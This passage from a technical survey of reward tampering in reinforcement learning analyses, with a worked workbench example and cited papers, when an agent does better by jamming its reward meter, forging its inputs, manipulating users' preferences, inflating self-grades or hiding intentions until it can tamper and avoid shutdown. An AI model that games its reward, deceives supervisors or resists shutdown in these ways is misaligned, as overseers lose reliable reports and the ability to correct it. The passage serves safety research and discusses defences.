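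The agent can learn the whole intended reward function in finite expected time if every state's reward is visible from a state that is known to be safe or from more than $2q$ states. In the latter case, at most $q$ of the readings are wrong, so a majority vote gives the correct reward. Under either condition, an agent that maximises the expected intended reward has an average regret per step that approaches zero.

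These theorems rest on two assumptions that one has to check in each application. The first is that whether a reading is true depends on where the agent receives it, not on which state it describes. That fits a faulty sensor better than a supervisor who consistently misjudges one kind of situation. The second is that the agent can get from any state to any other. The workbench example violates this because the agent can never leave the state it enters by pressing the switch. We could make a majority of readings correct by adding an inspector's report, visible from the bench and the corridor, that idling beside a jammed meter is worth 0. But the proof has the agent explore by walking at random, so it could still press the switch and be unable to return to the other states.

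Decoupled feedback also helps only if the agent pursues the intended reward. An agent that maximises the meter reading could believe the inspector's report and still press the switch.

### Changing the reward function

The corruption function never changes. If an action breaks the meter, a corrupt-reward process has to represent this as a move to a state where the meter is broken. The 2021 paper on reward tampering by Everitt and colleagues instead represents it as a change in the reward parameter θ. If rewards may also depend on the action, as at the workbench, we have

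$$\hat r_t = R(s_t,a_t;\theta_t), \qquad \dot r_t = R(s_t,a_t;\theta_*).$$

The addition to the standard model is a rule for how θ changes, given by the probabilities

$$P(\theta_{t+1} \mid \theta_t, \theta_*, s_t, a_t).$$

This rule covers both the agent's interference and the user's updates. It includes $\theta_*$ because a user who corrects the reward function moves it towards the intended one.

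Since the agent may influence θ legitimately, the model also needs a set of state-action pairs that the designer assumed the agent would stay within. The agent tampers with the reward function if it influences the function by leaving this set. In the gridworld with rocks and diamonds, the initial reward function wrongly rewards rocks. The designer assumes that the agent will neither step on the parameter tiles nor walk around the user, who would correct the function. An agent that avoids the user to escape correction is therefore tampering, even if it never touches the parameters. The best policy for an agent that maximises observed reward is to set both parameters to +1 and then collect both rocks and diamonds.

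For the workbench, let θ be either *intact* or *jammed*, with $\theta_*$ equal to *intact*. The setting changes from intact to jammed when the agent walks on from the last position in the corridor, and it never changes back. The designer excludes only that state-action pair. Walking down the corridor and turning round before the switch wastes time but is not tampering.

### Forging the input

The reward function may be intact and still give the wrong number because it receives false information. To model this, Everitt and colleagues assume that the function receives an observation of the state instead of the state itself. A second parameter, $\theta^O_t$, determines how the observation depends on the state:

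$$o_t = O(s_t;\theta^O_t).$$

Input tampering occurs when the agent moves $\theta^O$ outside the range the designer intended. That range has to allow some variation because ordinary actions, such as a robot turning its head, change the relation between the room and the camera image without being tampering.

In the gridworld version, the reward function counts the diamonds that the agent's camera shows in the goal area. The camera covers four tiles. The agent adds a fake diamond to the view by visiting a special tile, as if it had taped a small picture to the lens. The agent gets the largest reward by covering all four tiles with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

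The modeler has to specify which features of the state matter for the task. If the agent holds a picture in front of the camera, the camera still shows what is in front of it, so the image's relation to the full state is unchanged, but its relation to the number of real diamonds is different. The paper also describes input tampering as a form of gaming, because the agent fools a function that it has not altered. Under the definitions used here, it is tampering because the inputs are part of the reward process.

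If the agent and the reward function share a camera, forging the function's input with fake pictures also deprives the agent of information it may need. Changing the function does not have this disadvantage, and neither does forging the input when the cameras are separate. In Ring and Orseau's delusion box, too, the reward-maximiser could falsify its reward without losing its view of the world.

The jammed meter fits either description. If the meter is the device that converts work into reward, the switch changes the reward function. If a separate program awards whatever number the meter shows, the switch leaves that program intact but falsifies its input. The observed rewards are the same in both cases, but the distinction matters to anyone trying to remove the incentive to tamper, because a remedy for one kind of tampering doesn't in general work for the other.

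This framework needs more information than the others because the designer has to specify which part of the world is the reward function, which behaviour is acceptable and which features matter for the task. The formal results also assume a single, fixed intended task.

### Feedback that is not a reward

People can also train an agent by showing it what to do or by telling it how good an action is in the long run. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, define a corrupt-feedback process that covers such cases. At each step the agent takes an action $a_t$ and may also submit a query $k_t$. The feedback provider computes a reply $D_{t+1} = \delta(s_t,k_t)$, and the agent receives

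$$\tilde D_{t+1} = c(s_{t+1}, k_t, D_{t+1}),$$

where $c$ is a corruption function. The person who designs the agent chooses the feedback function $\delta$. Ordinary reward is the case where the query is the agent's own action and the reply is the intended reward for it. With other choices, the reply could be a demonstration, or an assessment of an action that the agent is only considering. The intended reward function serves to evaluate the agent, which never observes it directly.

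Kumar and colleagues distinguish secure feedback, where the agent receives what the provider sent, from accurate feedback, where what the provider sent represents the designer's true preferences. They assume that feedback is accurate but not that it is secure, so their process includes tampering but not gaming. The 2017 corrupt-reward process requires neither assumption. A permanent change to the feedback function counts as corrupting its output at every later step, provided the agent receives the same feedback either way.

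Small details of timing can change the trade-off. The corruption function $c$ uses the state *after* the action, so if it returns 1 whenever the agent has pressed the switch, the step that ends in the press already earns 1. The agent then goes without reward for four steps instead of five. To reproduce the original example, $c$ has to leave the reading at 0 when the action was to walk on.

The paper also describes three limitations of this process. It assumes that the state and the query reach the feedback provider uncorrupted, so modelling forged inputs requires an extension. Its states have no internal structure, so the modeller must decide by hand what can corrupt what. It also uses one corruption function $c$ for every kind of feedback, though a realistic $c$ has to depend on the kind used. For example, a supervisor who reads false news may wrongly approve of the agent's work, while the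 supervisor's bank balance stays correct.

REALab, a platform for simulated 3D environments, deals with these gaps by making the feedback a physical object. One of its storage devices is a pair of blocks, and the distance between them along one axis represents the reward. The provider records a new value by placing the first block relative to the *original* position of the second. If the agent pushes the first block, the provider's next entry corrects the error, but if it pushes the second, all later readings are wrong. Corruption thus follows from ordinary physics, and the designer doesn't have to specify it. Comparing the number the provider recorded with the number the agent read measures the corruption. But Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to tell active tampering from a failure to keep the mechanism working.

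### Causal influence diagrams

In all these models, the agent can influence something that affects its observed reward. A causal influence diagram shows such relations without the numbers. Its nodes represent variables and its arrows represent causal influence, with no loops. Square nodes are the agent's decisions, diamonds are the utilities it maximises, and round nodes are everything else. An arrow into a decision instead means that the agent knows the variable the arrow comes from when it decides.

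For the instrumental control incentive, which the previous section defined by a hypothetical change to one variable, *Agent Incentives* gives a graphical test. A diagram with one decision $D$ admits an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$ if and only if it has a directed path

$$D \to \dots \to X \to \dots \to U$$

from the decision through $X$ to a utility node $U$.

The word "admits" means that the incentive exists for at least one choice of numbers. If there is no path from $D$ to $X$, the agent's decision cannot change $X$, and if there is no path from $X$ to $U$, $X$ cannot affect utility. In either case the hypothetical change leaves utility the same, so no choice of numbers produces an incentive. If the whole path exists, some choice of numbers does produce one, so no test based only on the arrows could rule out more cases.

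We can apply the test to the workbench by treating the choice of a whole plan as a single decision, which the paper allows for Markov decision processes. The diagram has four nodes: the plan $D$, the agent's activity $W$ (working, walking or idling at each step), the meter's setting $\Theta$ and the observed return $U$. The plan affects the return through the activity, $D \to W \to U$, which is the path the designer intended, and through the meter's setting, $D \to \Theta \to U$. Because of the second path, the diagram admits a control incentive on the meter's setting.

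The agent would earn more if the meter had been jammed from the start, so the meter's initial setting has what the paper calls value of control. But the setting is fixed before the agent acts, and no path leads from the decision to it, so there is no control incentive.

A diagram can prove that an incentive is absent but not that a particular agent has one, because an arrow means only that one variable *may* depend on another. Suppose a jammed meter sticks at 0.8 instead of 1. The arrows stay the same, because the plan still affects the setting and the setting still affects the return. But the best plan is now to work throughout, which gives 0.8 per step, and the agent would still receive 0.8 per step if the meter jammed along the way. Jamming makes no difference to the agent's return under that plan, so the agent has no control incentive.

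Even where the incentive exists, the diagram doesn't show how strong it is. Whether the workbench agent will press the switch depends on the rewards, the length of the corridor and the discount factor.

Finding no control incentive also does not guarantee a policy that never tampers. The proof takes the arrows as given, so if an engineer doesn't know about the switch and draws no arrow from the plan to the meter's setting, the test will miss the agent's incentive. An agent may also disturb a variable that it has no incentive to control. For example, if the meter no longer affects the agent's utility but the shortest way to fetch materials runs over the meter's cable, the best plan may break the meter as a side effect.

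When the agent makes several decisions, a variable may affect later rewards only through the agent's later actions. Everitt and colleagues (2021) note that the agent can then gain from influencing the variable only by making it more informative. For example, if a temperature reading affects the agent's reward only by changing what the agent does next, the agent can gain by wiping dust off the thermometer to make the reading more informative.

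### Whether the reward parameter is part of the state

Much of the disagreement about whether agents "want" to tamper comes down to where θ is. Suppose first that θ is part of the state. The agent observes the pair $(s,\theta)$, and its actions change both parts. If θ has finitely many settings, this is an ordinary Markov decision process with a fixed reward table, whose entries are now indexed by $s$, θ and the action. The Bellman equation becomes

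$$V^*(s,\theta) = \max_a \Big\{ R(s,a;\theta) + \gamma \sum_{s',\theta'} P(s',\theta' \mid s,\theta,a)\, V^*(s',\theta') \Big\}.$$

Pressing the switch is an ordinary action, so the theorem that some deterministic, stationary policy is optimal still applies. If the agent can't observe θ, the process is partially observed and the agent's policy may need to use the history. Dynamic-reward processes, in which a person's preferences can change over time, also include θ in the state.

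The workbench process was already of this kind, because one of its six states was "the agent has pressed the switch". Nothing in that process marks the press as tampering. The Bellman equation handles it the same way it would handle recharging a battery. The label comes from the intended parameter $\theta_*$ and the designer's assumptions about acceptable behaviour, and the agent's objective contains neither of these.

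The agent's own policy is harder to include in the state, because the standard theory compares policies on the assumption that the agent will keep following the one it chooses. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, drop this assumption and let an action change the policy itself, so an agent that adopts a policy now may not follow it forever. Suppose a second switch replaced the workbench agent's program with one that only idles. An agent that plans as if it would always follow its present policy would wrongly expect to go back to work after pressing that switch.

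Now suppose the reward function is fixed outside the state, as a table over $s$ and $a$. The agent can still walk down the corridor and press something, but this can't change the reward function. Working honestly earns 0.8 at every step and nothing else earns more, so it is optimal for every discount factor. The model contains nothing the agent could tamper with, so it would be a mistake to present this as a finding that the agent has no reason to tamper.

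Two people can therefore disagree about whether a reward-maximising agent will press the switch because they have different objectives in mind. An agent that maximises $\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t;\theta_*)$ will not press it, since the reward function rewards work and pressing the switch produces none. An agent that maximises $\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t;\theta_t)$ may well press it, since the meter will then read 1. The theory of optimal policies does not determine which of these agents a given machine resembles, because that depends on the machine's design and training. For an agent that maximises the second sum, the theory does determine whether walking to the switch and pressing it is optimal.

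## When a policy that never tampers is optimal

Like any other policy, one that never tampers is optimal for an agent that maximises observed reward if and only if the agent could not get more of that reward by acting differently in the situations it actually reaches.

### The criterion

Let the state include the reward parameter, so that the theorem about optimal policies applies, and let $\pi$ be a stationary policy under which an agent starting in state $s_0$ never tampers. Call a state "reached" if an agent that follows $\pi$ has some chance of entering it. With $\gamma$ above 0, $\pi$ earns the highest possible observed return from $s_0$ if and only if

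$$Q^*(s,a) \le V^\pi(s) \quad \text{for every reached state } s \text{ and every action } a.$$

The actions include tampering and anything that leads towards it.

The "if" half follows from the condition at $s_0$. The agent starts there, so $s_0$ is a reached state, and the condition gives $V^*(s_0) = \max_a Q^*(s_0,a) \le V^\pi(s_0)$. No policy earns more than $V^*(s_0)$, so $\pi$ earns exactly that.

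For the "only if" half, suppose some action $a$ in a reached state $s$ has $Q^*(s,a) > V^\pi(s)$, and that an agent following $\pi$ is in $s$ at step $t$ with probability $q > 0$. Now change the policy in one respect: if the agent is in $s$ at step $t$, it takes $a$ and acts optimally from then on. This raises the return from $s_0$ by

$$q\,\gamma^t \big(Q^*(s,a) - V^\pi(s)\big),$$

which is positive, so $\pi$ was not optimal.

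The proof never uses the fact that $\pi$ doesn't tamper, so whether honesty is optimal depends only on rewards, transitions and the discount factor.

The right-hand side of the condition is the policy's own value. Replacing it with $Q^*(s,\text{honest action})$ would be a mistake, because $Q^*$ is the value of taking the honest action now and acting optimally from the next step onwards, which may involve tampering.

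### Solving the workbench example

An agent that always works earns a return of $0.8/(1-\gamma)$. An agent that sets off for the switch at once earns nothing for five steps and then 1 per step, for a return of $\gamma^5/(1-\gamma)$. An agent that works for a while before setting off earns a weighted average of these two returns, so it can't do better than both.

| Discount factor | Always working | Going to the switch at once |
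|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8 | 5.9 |
| 0.956 | 18.3 | 18.3 |
| 0.99 | 80 | 95.1 |
| 0.999 | 800 | 995 |

The values are equal when $\gamma^5 = 0.8$, or $\gamma \approx 0.956$. Honest work is optimal from the bench for smaller $\gamma$, and tampering is optimal for larger $\gamma$. Without discounting, over a fixed number of steps $H$, work earns $0.8H$ and tampering earns $H-5$. These are equal at $H = 25$, and tampering earns more when $H$ is larger.

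At $\gamma = 0.99$ the criterion fails at the bench, because setting off for the switch has an optimal action value of 95.1, while always working has a value of 80. The action "work" has an optimal action value of 94.9, which is the value of working for one step and then going to the switch. Delaying the walk by a step lowers the value by only 0.15, so an agent that has worked for a while without tampering may still be following a nearly optimal policy that tampers later.

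At $\gamma = 0.9$ the criterion holds at the bench, which is the only state the agent reaches if it always works. It can fail in the corridor. Suppose walking back takes as many steps as walking out, and an errand leaves the agent two steps down the corridor. The switch is now three steps away and worth $0.9^3 \times 10 = 7.3$, while going back to work is worth $0.9^2 \times 8 = 6.5$. A policy that is optimal in *every* state would press the switch from there, even though it never tampers if the agent starts at the bench. Whether a policy never tampers therefore depends on where the agent starts, which an accident or an errand can change.

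In general, if honest work earns $h$ per step, a jammed meter reads $m$, and reaching the switch takes $k$ unrewarded steps, tampering is better exactly when $\gamma^k m > h$. Each of these numbers can decide the matter:

| Change to the example | Tampering is better when |
|---|---|
| None | $\gamma > 0.956$ |
| The switch is ten steps away | $\gamma > 0.978$ |
| The switch is one step away | $\gamma > 0.8$ |
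| The jammed meter reads 1.6 | $\gamma > 0.871$ |
| Honest work earns 0.95 | $\gamma > 0.990$ |
| Honest work earns 1 | never |
| The jammed meter reads 0.8 | never |

If honest work already gives the highest reward the meter can show, tampering cannot increase the agent's total reward. If the agent has to stop working and walk five steps to reach the switch, tampering is strictly worse. If it could press the switch while working, without losing any reward, tampering would be exactly as good, so some optimal policies would tamper and some would not.

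A designer can also discourage tampering by subtracting a one-off penalty from the observed reward when the agent leaves the bench for the corridor. At $\gamma = 0.99$, any penalty above $95.1 - 80 = 15.1$ makes honest work optimal. Unlike the shaping bonuses of Ng and colleagues, which leave the optimal policy unchanged, this penalty is meant to change it. A penalty on the step that ends in the press has to exceed 15.7, because the agent discounts it by four steps. A penalty after the press would have no effect, because the meter then reads 1 whatever happens. The threshold for the penalty on leaving the bench is $(\gamma^5 - 0.8)/(1-\gamma)$, which rises with $\gamma$. It is about 195 at $\gamma = 0.999$ and grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

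An agent that tampers optimally may still do its job. Once the meter is jammed, working and idling both give a reward of 1 per step, so both are optimal. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the *intended* return, which is what the designer cares about, is 80 if the agent never tampers, 76.1 if it tampers and then goes back to work, and 0 if it tampers and idles. Optimality alone doesn't determine whether the agent works or idles after tampering. But if its reward still includes any deduction for working, such as a small one for energy use, idling becomes strictly better.

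### Long horizons

A more patient agent has more reason to tamper at the workbench because it loses reward for the walk only once and collects the gain at every later step. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a general result of this kind in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, θ is the cognitive state of a person whose preferences an AI system can change, and the system maximises the sum of the rewards that the person assigns to each step at the time. This is the sum of observed rewards without the discount factor.

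In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. In his natural state Bob rates this at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates it at +100. The system loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each later one, so influencing Bob is optimal for any horizon longer than two steps.

The theorem applies to a finite process with deterministic transitions and two settings of θ. The process starts in the uninfluenced setting, and the agent can reach the influenced setting only by taking a particular action in a particular state, after which it cannot return. If some policy earns a higher average reward per step after influencing θ than any policy earns without influencing it, then for every sufficiently long horizon, every optimal policy influences θ.

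To prove this, Carroll and colleagues build a policy that takes the shortest route to the relevant state, takes the influence action and then follows the better policy. The steps needed to get there don't affect the long-run average. If the averages differ by more than some $\epsilon > 0$, the totals over $h$ steps eventually differ by more than $\epsilon h$. So each uninfluencing policy has a lower total beyond some horizon, and since there are finitely many such policies, one horizon works for all of them.

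That last step leaves out policies that depend on how much time remains, which can matter when the horizon is fixed. The argument easily extends to them because any long path in a finite deterministic process consists of loops plus a short remainder. A time-dependent policy can therefore beat the best long-run average by at most a fixed total, which a gain that grows with the horizon eventually exceeds.

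The workbench meets every condition because moves are deterministic, the meter is either intact or jammed, nobody can repair a jammed meter, and the averages are 1 and 0.8. The theorem guarantees that a threshold exists, and direct calculation shows that it is 25 steps.

The conclusion depends on the difference in averages and on the influence being permanent. If a jammed meter reads 0.8, the averages are equal, and honest work stays four points ahead however long the horizon. If the jammed meter reads 1 but an engineer repairs it 20 steps after the press, removes the switch and returns the agent to the bench, the agent gains $20 \times 0.2 = 4$ points from tampering. This only offsets the $5 \times 0.8 = 4$ points it lost, so tampering does not win at any horizon. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the influence is permanent.

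When the averages do not differ in this way, a longer horizon can make influence less attractive. Carroll and colleagues give an example in which leaving θ alone earns 1 per step, while influence earns −10 twice and then 9, 8, 7 and so on downwards. Influence is optimal only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. In another of their examples, the long-run averages are equal and influence is optimal at every odd horizon but at no even one. Clickbait raises engagement now but erodes users' trust later, so a recommender that looks only one step ahead favors it, while one with a longer horizon may not. Shortening the horizon therefore removes only the kinds of tampering whose benefits take time to arrive.

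Influence in this theorem is also broader than tampering. The system influences θ whenever θ develops differently from how it would have if the system had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues compare Bob's case with Diana's. Diana is too tired to exercise, and her AI trainer could nudge her until she is glad of it. The two processes have the same states, transitions and numbers, yet most people would judge them differently. As in the gridworld where the user sets the parameters, the designer has to say which influence is acceptable.

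Maximising the sum of observed rewards can even lead a system to influence a person who opposes the influence in both states. Suppose Carroll and colleagues' user rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0 in the natural state, and at 25 and 20 in the influenced state. Inaction scores 5 points higher in both states, but both ratings are higher in the influenced state, and the system has to keep influencing the user to hold them there. The optimal policy therefore influences the user until the last step. This conclusion assumes that ratings from the two states are on the same scale, which is harmless for a meter, since the agent simply maximises the readings, but is a substantive claim about a person's judgements.

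### Tampering that is always within reach

In the workbench example, the corridor keeps an impatient agent from tampering. Two further results do not use a corridor, which makes their conclusions stronger but limits them to fewer situations.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, asks whether an agent that maximises a single reward can be corrigible, meaning roughly that it lets people shut it down or correct it and otherwise does its task. Proposition 1 considers partially observed processes in which some catastrophic states have positive reward and one action shuts the agent down, making every later reward 0. Another action, REWIRE, replaces all later rewards the first time it is used with a constant $\bar r$, which is more than twice the highest reward the agent could otherwise get. Nayebi concludes that no single reward function makes agents corrigible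 across this class of processes.

The tampering part of the proof is that if every reward from the moment of rewiring equals $\bar r$, rewiring is worth $\bar r/(1-\gamma)$, and any course of action without it is worth less. A never-tampering policy therefore fails the criterion in every state.

The proof counts the tampered reward from the step on which the agent rewires. If the new reward instead starts one step later, as the word "subsequent" suggests, and the rewiring step earns nothing, then tampering is better than earning the highest honest reward $M$ at every step only if $\gamma \bar r > M$. An $\bar r$ above $2M$ guarantees this when $\gamma$ is at least ½, which covers the patient agents that people usually worry about. A less patient agent may do better by not tampering. For example, with $\gamma = 0.4$, $M = 1$ and $\bar r = 2.1$, tampering is worth 1.4, while earning $M$ at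 every step is worth 1.67.

The proposition depends entirely on the assumption about $\bar r$. A designer can't avoid the assumption by raising the reward for the task, because Nayebi defines $\bar r$ relative to the honest rewards. But the assumption fails if the reward channel has a ceiling and honest work earns at least half of it. This happens in the workbench, where the meter stops at 1 and work earns 0.8. The proposition doesn't need the assumption to be common, because a few bad environments are enough to show that no reward function is safe in every environment of a class. One still has to find out separately whether a given system is in one of those environments.

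Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a result that covers a ceiling. ("Wireheading" is an older name for an agent's manipulation of its own reward signal.) They assume that:

- rewards lie between 0 and 1;
- one action, $a_w$, brings an expected reward of 1 in every state;
- every task action brings at most $r_{\text{task}}$, which is below 1;
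- the agent can take $a_w$ in any state.

Taking $a_w$ forever is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is the most any policy can earn. A task action brings at most $r_{\text{task}}$ now and at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ later, so

$$Q^*(s,a_w) - Q^*(s,a) \ge 1 - r_{\text{task}} > 0.$$

This holds for every discount factor, including 0. An agent that cared only about the next reward would still tamper.

The result does not depend on the agent's patience because tampering here needs no preparation. If the switch is on the bench and works instantly, the workbench example satisfies the lemma's conditions, and each step of honest work loses at least 0.2. If the switch is at the end of the corridor, the lemma does not apply, because $a_w$ is not available at the bench. The lemma also requires task rewards to stay below 1. If the agent can do the task perfectly and the reward process gives it the full reward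 of 1, the difference is zero and honest work does as well as tampering.

Self-grading by a language model comes close to these assumptions. The model writes an answer $y$ and a grade $g$ between 0 and 1, and receives $g$ as its reward. It can always write a 1 without taking any steps beforehand, and it can still write a good answer. So the lemma predicts inflated grades, but it doesn't predict whether the answers will be good or bad, because both earn the same reward when graded 1.

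### What happened when models graded themselves

Africa and Ting tested this on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence. Africa and Ting scored the accuracy of the summaries by their overlap with a reference text. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

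There were three conditions. In the control condition, the reward was the true accuracy. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded itself, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the self-grading condition, the grade was the reward. The last two conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them must come from the link between grade and reward.

On summaries, Llama's reward in the self-grading condition rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting measure inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. On summaries, inflation was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and about 0.55 when the grade had no effect, so more than half of it was ordinary overconfidence and the remaining 0.37 or so appeared only when the model controlled its reward. On film reviews, inflation in the self-grading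 condition was about 0.20. In the honest condition, it was near zero or negative on both film reviews and arithmetic.

Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks make the certain payoff of a high grade more attractive early in training. Part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation, which is that inflation can't exceed 1 minus the accuracy. A task on which the model scores 0.05 therefore leaves room for far more inflation than a task it mostly gets right.

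Llama largely stopped attempting the task, whereas Mistral still reached an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades. This difference is unsurprising because good and bad answers tie when the reward ignores the answer, so training favors neither. The outcome then probably depends on the model's starting point and on chance.

The experiment shows that training can find this form of tampering when it takes a single number to carry out, but it provides little evidence about tampering that requires a plan. The models have 7 and 8 billion parameters, and Africa and Ting note that larger ones might not tamper, or might do so more subtly. Learners can also miss the optimum, so the lemma itself does not imply that training will find it.

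### Agents that are unsure what their reward depends on

So far the agent has known how its reward process works. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an advanced agent that has to learn its goal while acting in an unknown environment. Suppose people send it a large reward whenever they are satisfied with the state of the world. The agent could conclude that what counts is the state of the world, or that what counts is the sending of the reward. As long as nobody interferes with the reward, the two hypotheses fit the data equally well, and no observation can refute the hypothesis about the sending. An agent that takes that hypothesis seriously has a reason to intervene in how its reward arrives. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a plain-language version of the argument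 in The Conversation, concludes that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would likely be incompatible with humanity's survival.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compares a reward-maximising agent to a bear cub that does tricks for fish. Once grown, the bear realises that it can take the fish. Likewise, an agent that understands computers may notice that every time it succeeded, a high number appeared in some memory location. It could write the number there itself and receive the maximum reward at every step, even when it can't do what people ask. The paper calls this "uniquely rational" for an agent that takes reward maximisation seriously, and cites Cohen, Hutter and Osborne for the claim that tampering is optimal under mild assumptions.

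The agent first has to think of tampering. Developers watch their systems during training, so an agent may never have tampered and must work out from general knowledge that tampering would succeed. Bengio and colleagues accept that this takes a deep understanding of computing and machine learning, but they reply that AI companies are deliberately trying to produce that understanding because they want systems that can do AI research. The objection is sound for simple agents but becomes weaker as systems improve.

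The agent must also give the hypothesis enough weight, and the workbench shows how much is enough. Suppose the agent assigns probability $p$ to "my reward is whatever the meter shows" and $1-p$ to "my reward is for the work". It can press the switch and then carry on working, as in the original example. If the meter is what counts, this is worth 95.1 at $\gamma = 0.99$. If the work is what counts, it is worth 76.1, because the agent has only lost five steps. Always working is worth 80 either way. Pressing is therefore better when

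$$95.1\,p + 76.1\,(1-p) > 80,$$

that is, when $p$ exceeds about 21 per cent. At $\gamma = 0.999$ the threshold is about 2 per cent. So the agent need not be convinced, and it doesn't even have to find out which hypothesis is true.

Giving the agent a strong bias towards the intended hypothesis would help, but a more patient agent needs a stronger bias. A better defence would be for the agent to believe that its designers would mind a broken meter. The calculation above assumes that pressing the switch does no harm if the work is what counts. If the agent instead expects a heavy loss in that case, the threshold rises.

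A more basic objection is that a trained system may not represent reward as its goal at all. The Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* discusses whether such systems really optimise reward. Bengio and colleagues themselves describe an agent rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin had always been at the end of the level, and when researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level. It had learned neither to collect the coin nor to pursue reward. Their argument about "rational" agents therefore applies only to agents that do maximise reward.

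Tampering also has to be possible. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, a summary of the 2022 paper, points out that this assumption fails for simple systems with a restricted set of actions, and that internet access makes many complex actions available. In the extreme case, the reward table is fixed and outside the state, so no action affects the reward function.

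The argument also requires the agent to overcome people's attempts to stop it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne assume, in the summary's words, that an advanced agent "is likely to be able to beat a suboptimal agent" if winning is possible. The summary compares this with playing Go against AlphaGo, which beat the best human players. But in Go both sides start equal and know the rules, whereas people who run a computer can inspect it, copy it and unplug it, and the agent may not know what they can see.

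Unlike a fixed charge, a high enough risk of failure can make honest work better at every discount factor. Suppose the workbench agent's attempt to tamper fails with probability $d$, and people then switch it off, so that it earns nothing afterwards. Tampering is worth $(1-d)\gamma^5/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, honest work is better once $d$ exceeds about 16 per cent. If $d$ is 20 per cent or more, honest work is better at every discount factor, because a more patient agent has more to gain from success but also more to lose from being switched off.

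The same calculation shows that the agent gains by lowering $d$. Each percentage point it takes off $d$ gains it about 0.95 at $\gamma = 0.99$, while waiting one more step at the bench loses it at most 0.15. Bengio and colleagues argue similarly, without a calculation, that the agent would hide its intentions and appear to do its job until it could tamper safely, then try to prevent anyone from turning it off. If that is right, good behaviour under supervision is weak evidence that a reward-maximiser will stay honest.

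Even when tampering succeeds, it is optimal only if the tampered reward exceeds the honest reward by enough to make up for what the agent loses by tampering. Bengio and colleagues derive this gap from the fact that tampering yields the maximum reward at every step, whereas an honest agent sometimes fails. The gap is plausible for a general assistant with difficult tasks, but it doesn't exist for an agent that already earns the maximum, and calling tampering "uniquely" optimal is too strong wherever honest work does equally well. Their measure is long-term expected reward, so they also assume a patient agent. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the workbench agent still does best by working, even though it understands the switch perfectly and can certainly press it.

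Finally, Everitt and colleagues propose designs that remove the incentive to tamper by having the agent maximise something other than observed reward. Cohen and colleagues discuss several other approaches and have concerns about each. One is myopia, in which the agent ignores the later rewards that would make walking to the switch worthwhile. Another is quantilization, in which the agent picks at random among the better actions of a trusted source instead of searching for the best possible action.

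## Comparing policies within a restricted set

Myopia and quantilization both keep the agent away from some policies. Designers can also restrict the agent in other ways, such as removing an action, capping the probability of tampering, keeping the agent close to a trusted policy or stopping training early. In each case, we can ask which of the remaining policies is best and how much we can infer about tampering from the answer.

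### What the best policy in a set establishes

A policy is best in a restricted policy set if it belongs to the set and no other member has a higher return. At $\gamma = 0.99$, always working is the best never-tampering policy at the workbench, but it isn't optimal, because going to the switch earns 95.1 on the meter instead of 80.

Whether a better policy outside the set matters depends on what keeps the agent in the set. If an engineer compares a list of policies on paper and installs the winner in a robot that can only carry out that policy, the existence of a better one is harmless. But a robot that does its own planning could still find the policy worth 95.1.

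The kind of policy that is best also depends on how the designer restricts the set. Locking a door in front of the switch removes an action, leaving a smaller Markov decision process. Bellman's theorem applies to it, so some deterministic, stationary policy is best. A cap on the total probability of tampering removes no action, and the best policy under the cap may have to randomise and remember the result. If the workbench agent may tamper with probability at most 1 per cent, its best policy as measured by the meter is to choose at random once at the start, going to the switch with probability 0.01 and otherwise working forever. This earns 80.15. No stationary policy can do the same, because a stationary policy with any chance of reaching the switch repeatedly gives the agent that chance, and the agent eventually presses the switch with probability 1.

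### When two rewards rank policies in opposite orders

The best policy by the meter may be a bad one for the designer. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable relative to a policy set $\Pi$ if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the two functions. If no such pair exists, the functions are unhackable on that set, and an improvement in one return can never lower the other.

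In their example, a robot chooses which rooms to clean out of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner's reward is 1 for each room cleaned. If the robot's reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, the two rewards are unhackable, because cleaning the kitchen can at most make up for not cleaning one of the other rooms. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, they are hackable, because the robot earns more for cleaning just the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner would prefer to have the other two cleaned.

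The deterministic, stationary policies at the workbench produce only four courses of events from the bench:

| What the agent does | Observed, $\gamma=0.9$ | Intended, $\gamma=0.9$ | Observed, $\gamma=0.99$ | Intended, $\gamma=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works throughout | 8 | 8 | 80 | 80 |
| Presses the switch, then works | 5.9 | 4.7 | 95.1 | 76.1 |
| Presses the switch, then idles | 5.9 | 0 | 95.1 | 0 |
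| Wanders in the corridor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At $\gamma = 0.9$, observed and intended reward never rank two of these policies in opposite orders, so the two rewards are unhackable on this set. At $\gamma = 0.99$ they are hackable, because pressing the switch earns more observed reward than working but less intended reward.

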